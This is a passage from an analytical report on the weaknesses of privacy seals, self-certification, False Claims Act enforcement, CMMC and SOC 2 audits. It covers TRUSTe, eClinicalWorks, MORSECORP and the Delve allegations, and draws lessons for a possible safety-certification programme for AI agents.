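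There is little sign of enforcement since then. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the FTC's first privacy case under section 5 during Andrew Ferguson's chairmanship came only in March 2026 and concerned promises in a dating app's own privacy policy. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported in November that membership had passed 3,700 and mentioned no case against a member. These accounts could have left out a minor settlement, but there have probably been no orders, or almost none, under the present framework.

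Better administration may explain part of this. Commerce staff now read each applicant's draft policy and confirm that the applicant has registered with a body that hears complaints. They remind members to renew a month, two weeks and a day before the deadline, and publish a list of former members that says why each one left. These steps should prevent many of the lapses that Galexia found.

But they do not show what members do with data. In the first year, the department monitored compliance mainly by searching websites and social media, and reported no problems. Complaints from the public reveal little either. BBB National Programs, one of the bodies that hear them, received 87 from Europeans that year. Two were eligible, and it closed both because the complainants stopped replying. Duball reported that Alex Greenstein, the US official who runs the framework, told a European privacy conference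 in 2026 that a complaint would reach the FTC only if the company had admitted "some fairly serious malfeasance".

### The chance of being caught

The Safe Harbor counts give a rough estimate of p, the chance that a false claim leads to a loss. If the six companies of October 2009 came from a group of about 206, the chance was 2.9% in the year after the study. There were 39 cases from 2009 to 2015, an average of 5.6 a year. If about 206 false claims were in circulation throughout, the chance was 2.7% a year, and a claim that stayed up for three years had about an 8% chance of leading to a case (1 − 0.973³).

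The second calculation assumes that the number of false claims stayed roughly constant. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but that false claims remained common, which is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. The calculation also assumes that all 39 cases concerned false claims of membership. Some probably concerned other breaches, which would make the true chance lower. However, officials may have persuaded some companies to correct their websites without a public case. The estimate of a few per cent a year is therefore good only to an order of magnitude.

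For current members that broke the principles, the chance was probably smaller. Adding the 761 current members that failed Galexia's checks to the 206 lowers the figure to about 0.6% a year, although many of those failures were minor.

False membership claims were easy to detect. A small consultancy found all 206 with a web browser and a public list, but the agency that could punish them acted against very few. For an AI agent programme, p should therefore be the chance that somebody notices a false claim multiplied by the chance that somebody with authority then acts on it.

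With a 3% chance of being caught, a deliberate lie is unprofitable only if the loss is more than 33 times the gain. A company that saved $10,000 by neglecting its privacy duties would have to lose more than $333,000 if caught, and a settlement without a fine probably cost much less. But many of the 206 companies may have just forgotten to renew. A reminder email costs almost nothing and works better for them than a larger penalty.

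### TRUSTe and the missing rechecks

Companies could also pay a private certifier to vouch for them. The best known was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on the websites of Microsoft and eBay. The seal was meant to assure consumers that a site was open about how it used personal data and gave them choices about that use. TRUSTe said that it checked every year that each company still met its criteria, and that it looked for material changes to the company's privacy policy (Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014)).

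The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Galexia's study had already found that, in 2008, 26 companies with TRUSTe's Safe Harbor seal were not current members of Safe Harbor, and 11 of them had been out for more than a year. An annual check against the public list should have caught those 11.

The FTC also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in July 2008, but its customers' privacy policies still called it a non-profit after that. Connolly pointed this out publicly that December, almost six years before the FTC announced its settlement in November 2014.

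TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, to stop misrepresenting its checks and its corporate status, and to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. It did not admit wrongdoing. As Inside Privacy noted, the order did not address the companies that had displayed seals without a recheck, so consumers could not use it to tell which seals to doubt.

The payment was less than $200 per missed check, while TRUSTe charged its customers up to $7,999 a year. If a proper recheck took an employee more than a few hours, TRUSTe probably saved more by skipping it than it later paid. The payment alone would then not have deterred TRUSTe, even if it had been certain of being caught. Damage to its reputation may have hurt it more than the payment did, but TRUSTe stayed in business, and the European Commission lists it among the bodies that hear complaints under the present framework.

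### Were sites with a seal safer?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared websites with and without a TRUSTe seal. He checked about half a million of the most popular sites against TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

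SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Complicated sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email forms. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, had stricter entry requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a business-run consumer organisation, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Only 3 of BBBOnLine's 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy.

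The evidence that BBBOnLine's stricter seal worked is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe. A random pick of 287 ordinary sites would have included three or fewer bad ones about 7% of the time. Edelman wrote that the good result held up among complicated sites, but his table for that comparison shows a negative effect, which is also not statistically significant.

TRUSTe disputed the study on its blog, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that some of the worst sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Edelman accepted that the two organisations measured different things, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But he argued that consumers took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. He also disclosed that he sat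 on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong customers

Edelman attributed his result to adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the customers the seller least wants. Bad drivers, for instance, have more reason than good ones to buy generous car insurance. A famous online shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it, but a site that bundles spyware with free screensavers may gain a lot. If both can get the seal by filling in a form and paying a fee, the spyware site has more reason to apply.

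Edelman showed that a seal should increase a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A well-informed consumer should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Such a seal would disappear if everyone knew this. Edelman suggested it can survive because some consumers never learn and others learn slowly, so later, worse members benefit from the good reputation of the early ones. His figures fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, he judged the early members by how their sites behaved years later.

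Certifiers also have a reason to be lax. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* pointed out that they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine gained little from being strict. Its checks were slow, it built up a backlog of applicants, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. Its top fee was about the same as TRUSTe's, but applicants faced more scrutiny for a seal that many consumers could not tell from TRUSTe's.

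A safety seal for AI agents could have the same problem. An unknown start-up needs a seal more than a famous developer does, and helping such firms when their agents are safe is one of the best reasons to have one. But the seal becomes a problem if a developer with an unsafe agent can get it as cheaply as a careful competitor. A questionnaire about the developer's policies costs both of them the same, whereas a test in which outsiders try to trick the agent into paying forged invoices costs the careless developer more, because it has to repair the agent before it can pass.

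### The case for these programmes

Supporters of self-certification point out that small companies can afford it. Members of the Data Privacy Framework pay between $260 and $5,530 a year, depending on revenue, according to *IAPP Global Summit 2026* (LaCasse, 2026). Of the 3,500 companies that had joined by March 2026, 62% were small or medium-sized, and almost half had fewer than 100 employees. The main alternative is to put standard privacy clauses into the contract with each European partner, which is harder for a firm without a legal department. A programme that required an outside audit would probably have had far fewer members.

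Their other main argument is that a public promise gives the FTC something to enforce. Without a general privacy law, the FTC could do little about a company that mishandled European data but had never promised to protect it. Once the company certifies, breaking that promise may count as deception. The FTC told the European Commission that it looks for breaches of the framework in every privacy investigation, so a false certification can add to the charges in a case that began for another reason, as it did with GoDaddy.

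The value of this legal basis for enforcement depends on the agency that holds it. WilmerHale's account of 2019 suggests the FTC acted more often when Europe complained. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause, and the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework. Greenstein said the ruling had no practical effect on enforcement. The European Commission's next review, planned for 2027, is likely to look more closely at what the US agencies have enforced.

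Enforcement that relies on published promises also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. Galexia found 175 listed companies whose privacy policy was missing or unreachable, and Connolly doubted that the FTC could act against a company that had published no promise. The present framework requires companies to publish a privacy policy before joining. A company can still stay out and promise nothing, but it then has to find another lawful way to receive European data. Developers of AI agents face no comparable consequence for making no safety claims unless their customers or regulators demand them.

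## US health-record and defence software: false claims to a government that pays

A company that lied about its privacy practices usually escaped a fine the first time the FTC caught it. The penalty can be far larger if a false statement helps a company get money from the US government. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army, lets the government recover several times its loss and rewards people who expose the fraud. The Justice Department has used it against makers of health-record software and against a defence contractor that greatly overstated its own security score.

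### Triple damages and a share for the whistleblower

In this law, a "claim" is a request for payment, such as an invoice. A false safety claim matters if it makes an invoice false, for instance because the contract required a safe product and the supplier knew it wasn't delivering one. Under section 3729 of the U.S. Code (2010), the supplier then owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) lists penalties of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim when courts assess them after July 3, 2025.

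The supplier must have acted "knowingly", which means it knew the claim was false, avoided learning the truth, or recklessly disregarded it. An honest mistake doesn't meet this standard.

Suppose the company from the first section sells its purchasing agent to a federal agency for $2 million and sends 24 monthly invoices. If a court finds that the agent was worthless to the agency because the safety claim was false, the company owes $6 million in damages and between $343,000 and $687,000 in penalties. Even if the company gained the whole $2 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of having to pay exceeds about 31%. This is a much stronger deterrent than a settlement without a fine, but it would not deter a company that faced the 3% chance that applied to false Safe Harbor claims.

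Penalties matter more when the invoices are small and numerous. A thousand false invoices for $100 each would mean $300,000 in triple damages but at least $14.3 million in penalties, although a court may reduce an amount so far out of proportion to the harm.

The Act raises the chance of detection by paying informants. Anyone who knows of a fraud can file a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf. The government then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to *Our Successes*, a page by Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

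This makes it risky to involve many people in a fraud. If ten employees know about a false claim, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure may be lower. An employee who waits for the damages to grow risks losing the case to someone else, because only the first person to file can bring it.

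A court may reduce the damages from triple to double if the company tells officials everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and before any case has begun, and cooperates fully.

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits under the Act in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the previous record of 979 a year earlier, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The total in the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B* is also a record, but the Coalition points out that it includes judgments under appeal, one of them for $1.6 billion. Neither figure is specific to software or includes false claims that nobody reported.

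### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress set up payments to encourage American doctors and hospitals to replace paper files with electronic health records. To receive the money, they had to use certified software. A software company had to attest that its product met the health department's criteria, and then pass tests by an accredited, independent certifier. This was stricter than OpenID's arrangement because an outside body tested the product.

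eClinicalWorks, one of the largest companies in the business, obtained this certification. The government later alleged that it had done so by deception. Its account appears in Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the announcement of the settlement in May 2017.

One criterion required the software to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. These codes identify each medicine in the same way in every computer system. According to the government, the certification test used only 16 codes, and eClinicalWorks typed those 16 directly into its software. The software could therefore pass the test without reliably retrieving the codes for other medicines that doctors prescribed.

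The government also alleged that the software did not keep an accurate log of users' actions, and that in some situations it failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for dangerous drug interactions. It allegedly failed to meet a requirement to let doctors move their patients' data to a competitor's product as well. The Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks had concealed the faults from the certifier, and did not accuse the certifier of wrongdoing.

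eClinicalWorks had not billed the government for the subsidies. Its customers had, presumably in good faith, because their software had a genuine certificate. Gottlieb, Maida and Polacheck (2017), in *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions*, explain that the government's case was that the company had caused its customers to submit false claims. A software company can therefore be liable for public money that it never received.

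This can make a vendor's loss much larger than its gain. Suppose a vendor earns $10,000 from a doctor who collects $40,000 in subsidies. Triple damages would be $120,000, 12 times the vendor's gain, so a false certification becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 8%.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case in 2015 and received about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement. He had not worked for eClinicalWorks, so the reward can also attract people outside a company who come across a fault in its product.

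eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million between them. A developer paid another $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The founders were jointly liable for the company's share, so they could not count on the company's limited assets to protect them. The threat of personal liability could deter the founders of a start-up that has little money of its own.

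These payments settled claims over both the alleged false certification and alleged kickbacks to customers who promoted the company's product. *FCA Settlement Raises Questions For Health IT Industry* (Gottlieb, Maida and Polacheck, 2017) notes that eClinicalWorks did not admit liability. No court ruled on the facts either, so the story of the 16 codes remains an allegation.

The company also had to accept five years of supervision. It hired an outside organisation to assess its quality controls and report to the health department's inspector general twice a year. It had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, provide updated software for free, and transfer customers' data to a competitor without penalty if they wanted to leave. The last two terms helped the doctors who had relied on the certificate, whereas the FTC's settlement with TRUSTe did nothing for consumers who had relied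 on its seals.

### NextGen, and testing in real use

In July 2023 another health-record company, NextGen Healthcare, agreed to pay $31 million to settle similar allegations. The government said that NextGen had passed its certification tests using an additional product designed only to run the test scripts, and that the software it released lacked some required functions. Like the eClinicalWorks case, this one included allegations of kickbacks and ended without an admission of liability.

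Two changes to the programme came before the eClinicalWorks settlement, so they were not a response to it. A health department rule of October 2016 allowed the department to review certified products directly, instead of leaving this to the certifiers, and to suspend or terminate a certification. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law that December, required vendors to test their products in the kinds of place where customers use them. The department put this into effect with a 2020 rule that required vendors to publish a yearly plan for such tests and then the results.

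Testing in real use makes the alleged trick with the drug codes much harder, because doctors prescribe thousands of medicines and no vendor can predict which ones will come up. But the vendors design and carry out these tests themselves, so a dishonest vendor could choose clinics where its software works well, or measure something it knows will succeed.

### Building a product to pass a known test

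The allegations against eClinicalWorks and NextGen illustrate a weakness of any fixed test that the supplier knows in advance. Software that passes the test but can't do the job is often cheaper to build than software that can. An independent tester doesn't remove this weakness if it runs the same test every time.

The simplest remedy is to choose the test questions at random. If the certifier had drawn 16 codes from the full database on the day of the test, a product that contained only 16 codes would almost certainly have failed. A small random sample is still a weak test of a product that handles most codes. Software that could retrieve 90% of all codes would have about a 19% chance of retrieving all 16 (0.9¹⁶). The certifier would need to test 29 codes to bring that chance below 5%.

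Developers of AI agents could cheat in the same way. If a safety standard came with a fixed set of 500 forged invoices, the purchasing company could store a list of them and have its agent refuse anything on it. It could also train the agent on the 500 forgeries. This would be harder to detect and might not be dishonest, since the company might sincerely believe it had solved the problem.

An agent programme would therefore need new forgeries for each test, written after the developer submits the version it wants certified. A single set of tests would not stay secret for long, because many agents run on their developers' own servers, where a developer can record every invoice the tester sends and prepare for the next attempt.

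Fresh tests conflict with one of the best features of the OpenID programme, the public test suite that any customer can run. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the scoring rules and all the forgeries from past tests, and keep only the next set private. Customers could then repeat an old test exactly. If an agent did much better on old forgeries than on new ones, the certifier would have good reason to suspect that the developer had built it to pass the test.

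Testing in real use is also harder for fraud than for drug codes, because fraud is rare. If one invoice in a thousand is forged, a tester examining 2,000 real invoices would expect to find only two forgeries. It would be better for the tester to add its own forgeries to a customer's ordinary invoices, with the customer's permission and a way to stop the money from leaving the account. This would also make the test harder for the agent to recognise.

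### MORSECORP's security score

American defence contractors often hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires them to protect it with the 110 security controls in NIST SP 800-171. For years it relied on contractors to score themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses up to five for each control it hasn't put in place, depending on the control's importance, so a score can be as low as −203.

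MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company had reported losing 6 of the 313 points a contractor can lose, and the consultant found it had lost 252. MORSECORP left the false score in the department's system until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after it received a subpoena about its security.

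These facts are firmer than those in the eClinicalWorks case, because MORSECORP admitted them as part of its settlement in March 2025. *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) lists the admissions. The company also admitted that it had not put all the required controls in place between January 2018 and February 2023, and that for more than four years it had let another company host its email without making sure the host met the department's security requirements.

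MORSECORP did not admit knowing that the score of 104 was false when it reported it, and it may have misunderstood the controls. The government's claim that the company knowingly billed the Army and Air Force while breaking its contracts remained an allegation. However, the consultant's warning would have made it hard for the company to plead ignorance for the last 11 months.

According to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued as a whistleblower in January 2023. He received $851,000, or 18.5% of the $4.6 million settlement. As far as the public record shows, the consultant did not report the problem to the government. A rule like FIDO's, which makes laboratories report to the certifier too, would have required the consultant to do so.

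*For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to correct its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The Act can therefore punish a supplier that leaves a claim in place after learning that it is false. This is a useful addition to OpenID's rules, which leave suppliers to correct or withdraw their own declarations.

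Such cases could also discourage suppliers from looking for problems. A contractor that never hires a consultant can more easily say that it believed its score. The rule on reckless disregard only reduces this advantage, because prosecutors must still show that the contractor had reason to doubt the score. The developer of an AI agent would likewise be tempted not to test its product too closely. A programme can counter this by requiring regular tests.

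### The defence certification programme and its suspension

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that contractors protect its information. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relies on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have introduced outside assessment and certification for contractors that hold more sensitive information.

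On July 13, 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the immediate suspension of that second phase and all later stages, and a 60-day review of the whole programme. In the meantime, Department officials may not impose new requirements for an outside assessment at Level 2, according to *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*, the law firm Taft's summary of a memorandum to them.

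The Department of War describes the programme as paused in its first phase, with self-assessment at two levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the contractor holds | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | Sensitive but unclassified information |
| Security requirements | 15 | 110 |
| Self-assessment | Every year | Every three years |
| Affirmation of compliance | Every year | Every year |
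| Time to fix remaining gaps | None allowed | Up to 180 days for some requirements |

In the affirmation, a senior official of the contractor states that the company still meets the requirements. If a Level 2 contractor misses its yearly affirmation, its assessment lapses. This is an improvement on OpenID certifications, which never expire, and it costs very little. But the affirmation doesn't require a new assessment, so an official could sign in the second and third years without checking what had changed.

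The signature may matter most in court. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a paper from a North Carolina organisation that supports defence businesses, points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government. It also argues that enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessments. Signing every year also makes it harder for a company to say it forgot about an old score.

Contractors must still protect federal data and meet the same security requirements during the suspension, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* says that the department suspended only the outside audits and certifications that it would have introduced later in the year. A contractor that reports a false score therefore still risks a False Claims Act case, but an outsider is less likely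 to check the score before an employee complains.

The department says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments". Its announcement doesn't give the number of assessments, which would largely determine whether the threat of a check is serious. If officials checked 2% of contractors each year, a contractor with a false score would have about a 6% chance of being checked in the three years between self-assessments.

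### Costs, and a shortage of assessors

The department suspended outside assessment mainly because of its cost. It said the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the US Small Business Administration estimated that a small firm could spend about $593,800 on a certification that requires outside assessment, and about $388,600 if it could assess itself.

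By these figures, self-assessment still costs about 65% as much as certification. Most of the expense probably comes from security controls and paperwork, and contractors would have to bear much of it even if nobody checked them. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates may describe different kinds of firm. But it suggests that returning to self-assessment saves an honest contractor about a third of the cost, while a dishonest one can save nearly all of it by doing no security work and reporting a good score.

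There was also a shortage of assessors, which *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists alongside costs as a reason for the suspension. There were only about 100 approved assessors in May 2026, and the experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands to reduce fees and waiting times. If 30,000 contractors needed an assessment every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about two a week.

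An outside-assessment rule for AI agents could easily run into the same problem. Few people can test agents well, and a new version may need testing every few months instead of every three years. If the rule took effect before there were enough testers, developers would have to wait for approval, and the authorities would come under pressure to accept self-assessment again. Applying the rule first to the agents that could do the most harm would allow time for more people to become testers.

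Opponents of the suspension doubt that self-assessment can work. The Cyber AB, which accredits the programme's assessors and so has an obvious interest in the outcome, told the department that there was "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification and that self-assessment had already failed among defence contractors. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also argued against loosening the standard. The MORSECORP case supports them, but it involves only one contractor and came to light because the contractor's score was so badly wrong.

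Many companies welcomed the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that the department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which favoured a pause and some reform. This is unsurprising, since the department had asked the companies that would have to pay for the assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that assessors had asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policies, and acknowledged that the department still had to resolve this.

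Davies also objected, more fundamentally, that an assessment covers a contractor's security at one moment, whereas attackers constantly change their methods. She said the department therefore wants continuous checks. This is a good argument against relying on a certificate for three years. But a self-assessment also covers a single moment, and the contractor has more freedom to describe it favourably. The suspension therefore leaves the problem in place until the department introduces something better.

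The review could lead to more self-assessment. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, noted that the department had asked companies about "optimizing self-attestation capabilities". In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term fixes for the programme's long-standing problems.

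### Claims that involve no government money

The False Claims Act protects only the government's money. If the purchasing company lies to a private manufacturer about its agent's safety, the manufacturer can sue for breach of contract, and the FTC may act under deception law. But nobody can claim triple damages under the Act, and an employee who reveals the lie can't receive a share of them, even if another law protects staff at AI companies who report problems.

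Public money can be involved indirectly, as when a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare its bills to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. If the developer lied about the agent's accuracy and the agent then overcharged Medicare, the government might argue that the developer caused the false bills, as it argued about eClinicalWorks. The Act would not apply if the agent overcharged a private insurer.

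The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement in a sale to the government leads to liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If the government knew of a breach and paid in full anyway, the Court said, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. A federal agency that wants the Act's protection when it buys an AI agent should therefore write the safety requirements into the contract and make payment depend on them. It would be much harder to base a claim on a developer's general promise on its website that its agents are safe.

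## Delve and SOC 2: when the supplier pays the auditor

Most American software companies never sell to the Pentagon, but their customers also want proof that they protect data. The usual proof is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the company's security. The company chooses and pays the accountant. In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of writing the accountants' conclusions.

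### What a SOC 2 report is

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control is a safeguard, such as encrypting laptops or closing a former employee's accounts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC reports. A SOC 2 report can cover any combination of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of data processing. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

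For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its systems and controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor designs the tests, records the results and gives an opinion.

Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that this opinion is not a certification. It gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, and state laws allow only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to do the work. The Delaware Code, for instance, puts examinations under the AICPA's attestation standards in the same legal category as financial audits.

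Buyers ask for the report because they can't easily inspect a supplier's security themselves, and a supplier with a thousand customers couldn't let each of them inspect it. Many contracts now require one. The company from the first section would probably need a SOC 2 report to sell its purchasing agent to large firms. The report would cover how the company protects its customers' bank details, but not normally whether the agent pays forged invoices.

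Unlike OpenID's test logs, SOC 2 reports are confidential. Auditors restrict them to readers who know enough about the supplier's system to understand them. A buyer therefore sees only its own suppliers' reports and can rarely compare several by the same auditor.

### Compliance with ten hours of work

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). When Delve raised money in July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company promised to speed up compliance by using AI agents that would act like part of the customer's own team.

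The most detailed account of what customers received comes from Delve's main accuser, who claimed to work for a customer. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), the company's salespeople promised compliance with 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. When the customer threatened to go to a competitor, they cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second standard and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration tester, that would have been only $30 an hour. The customer says it got an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

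Delve's software allegedly came with most of the evidence already filled in. Customers could adopt ten standard risks as their own risk assessment and accept minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. They could also publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before doing any work. According to deepdelver, more than half of the measures on this customer's page did not exist.

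The customer had adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. When buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI used those policies to answer about 70% of the questions, and so repeated their false statements to the buyers.

### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports was open to the public. The sender called the reports "identical", according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Kaushik told customers that human error had exposed the document and that their reports were still valid.

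deepdelver and employees of other customers then searched the leaked files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. These counts show that the reports shared sentences, not that they were identical throughout.

The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports in the files, the auditor had been unable to test how the company handled security incidents, changes in key staff or the departure of a customer, because there had supposedly been none. If each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without a change in key staff, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million (0.95²⁵⁹).

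Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its systems. One draft, apparently a trial run of the software, included an auditor's report on a company called "g".

These were drafts, however, and an honest auditor could start from a template and replace whatever turned out to be wrong before signing. deepdelver compared drafts with final reports and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, but illustrated this with only two companies. An investigator with access to the final reports and the auditors' working papers could quickly establish whether the auditors changed anything before they signed.

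deepdelver also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers had gone to two firms, Accorp and Gradient, which Delve described as American but which operated from India. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a business blog. The auditors' location matters less than whether they held the necessary licences and carried out the tests, and the drafts alone can't establish either.

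### Delve's denial and the aftermath

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing audit reports or faking evidence. It said it collects evidence and gives customers a draft report to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve said the auditors supplied the report templates, and that similar wording is normal because most companies adopt standard controls. It said the board minutes were also templates, which customers were supposed to correct.

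In its response, Delve did not address why 259 reports had the same test results. Standard controls don't explain this, though they could explain why 493 reports described security software in the same words.

Delve soon offered customers free repeat audits, free penetration tests and formal letters from auditors to show to buyers. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. It had removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacted with audits. A company might take these steps whether it had been exposed as dishonest or had only been careless.

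Kaushik also said that the accuser was probably not a genuine whistleblower. He believed an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied internal data, including the spreadsheet. If so, readers have reason to doubt the accuser's motives and selection of evidence. But his account confirms that the spreadsheet was Delve's own.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company in early April. TechCrunch's headline was that the two had "parted ways", according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The Tech wrote that Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company.

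The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It can discipline its members and refer unlicensed auditors to state authorities. Its notice gives no outcome, and neither Delve's statements nor the press reports mention a court ruling or a regulator's finding. The alleged fraud therefore remained unproven in early December 2026.

### Who could have noticed

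An auditor that gave one of Delve's customers an unfavorable report could have lost much more than that customer's fee. For example, an audit firm that gets 200 clients a year from a vendor, at $1,000 each, could lose the whole $200,000 if one unwelcome report leads the vendor to send clients elsewhere. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an auditor's independence may also be at risk when a vendor sets the audit fee or the deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence.

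Low fees leave little time for testing. deepdelver reports being quoted less than $2,000 by a director of Gradient for a SOC 2 report and a second audit together, but did not publish the conversation. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on both.

The customers saw the ready-made evidence themselves, but they wanted the report. The accuser's employer realised that it had given buyers false answers and kept quiet because it hoped to win the contracts. It started investigating with other customers only after the leak.

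Buyers had more to lose, but in the accuser's experience, quite a few large companies never opened the report and only recorded that the supplier had one. This makes sense for an employee who has to approve dozens of suppliers, since nobody is likely to blame them for accepting a report that a licensed accountant signed. After the scandal, Lazzarotti, a privacy lawyer, advised buyers to keep asking questions once they have a supplier's SOC 2 report.

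Some buyers were already doing this. They asked for documents such as the penetration test report, which didn't exist, and the accuser's employer lost several contracts when the buyers' security reviews dragged on. But a buyer that rejects a supplier protects only itself. It has no particular reason to warn others, and it might fear a lawsuit if it did.

Auditors had noticed the general problem before the accusations. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* about template reports that differed only in the client's logo. He did not name the firms responsible.

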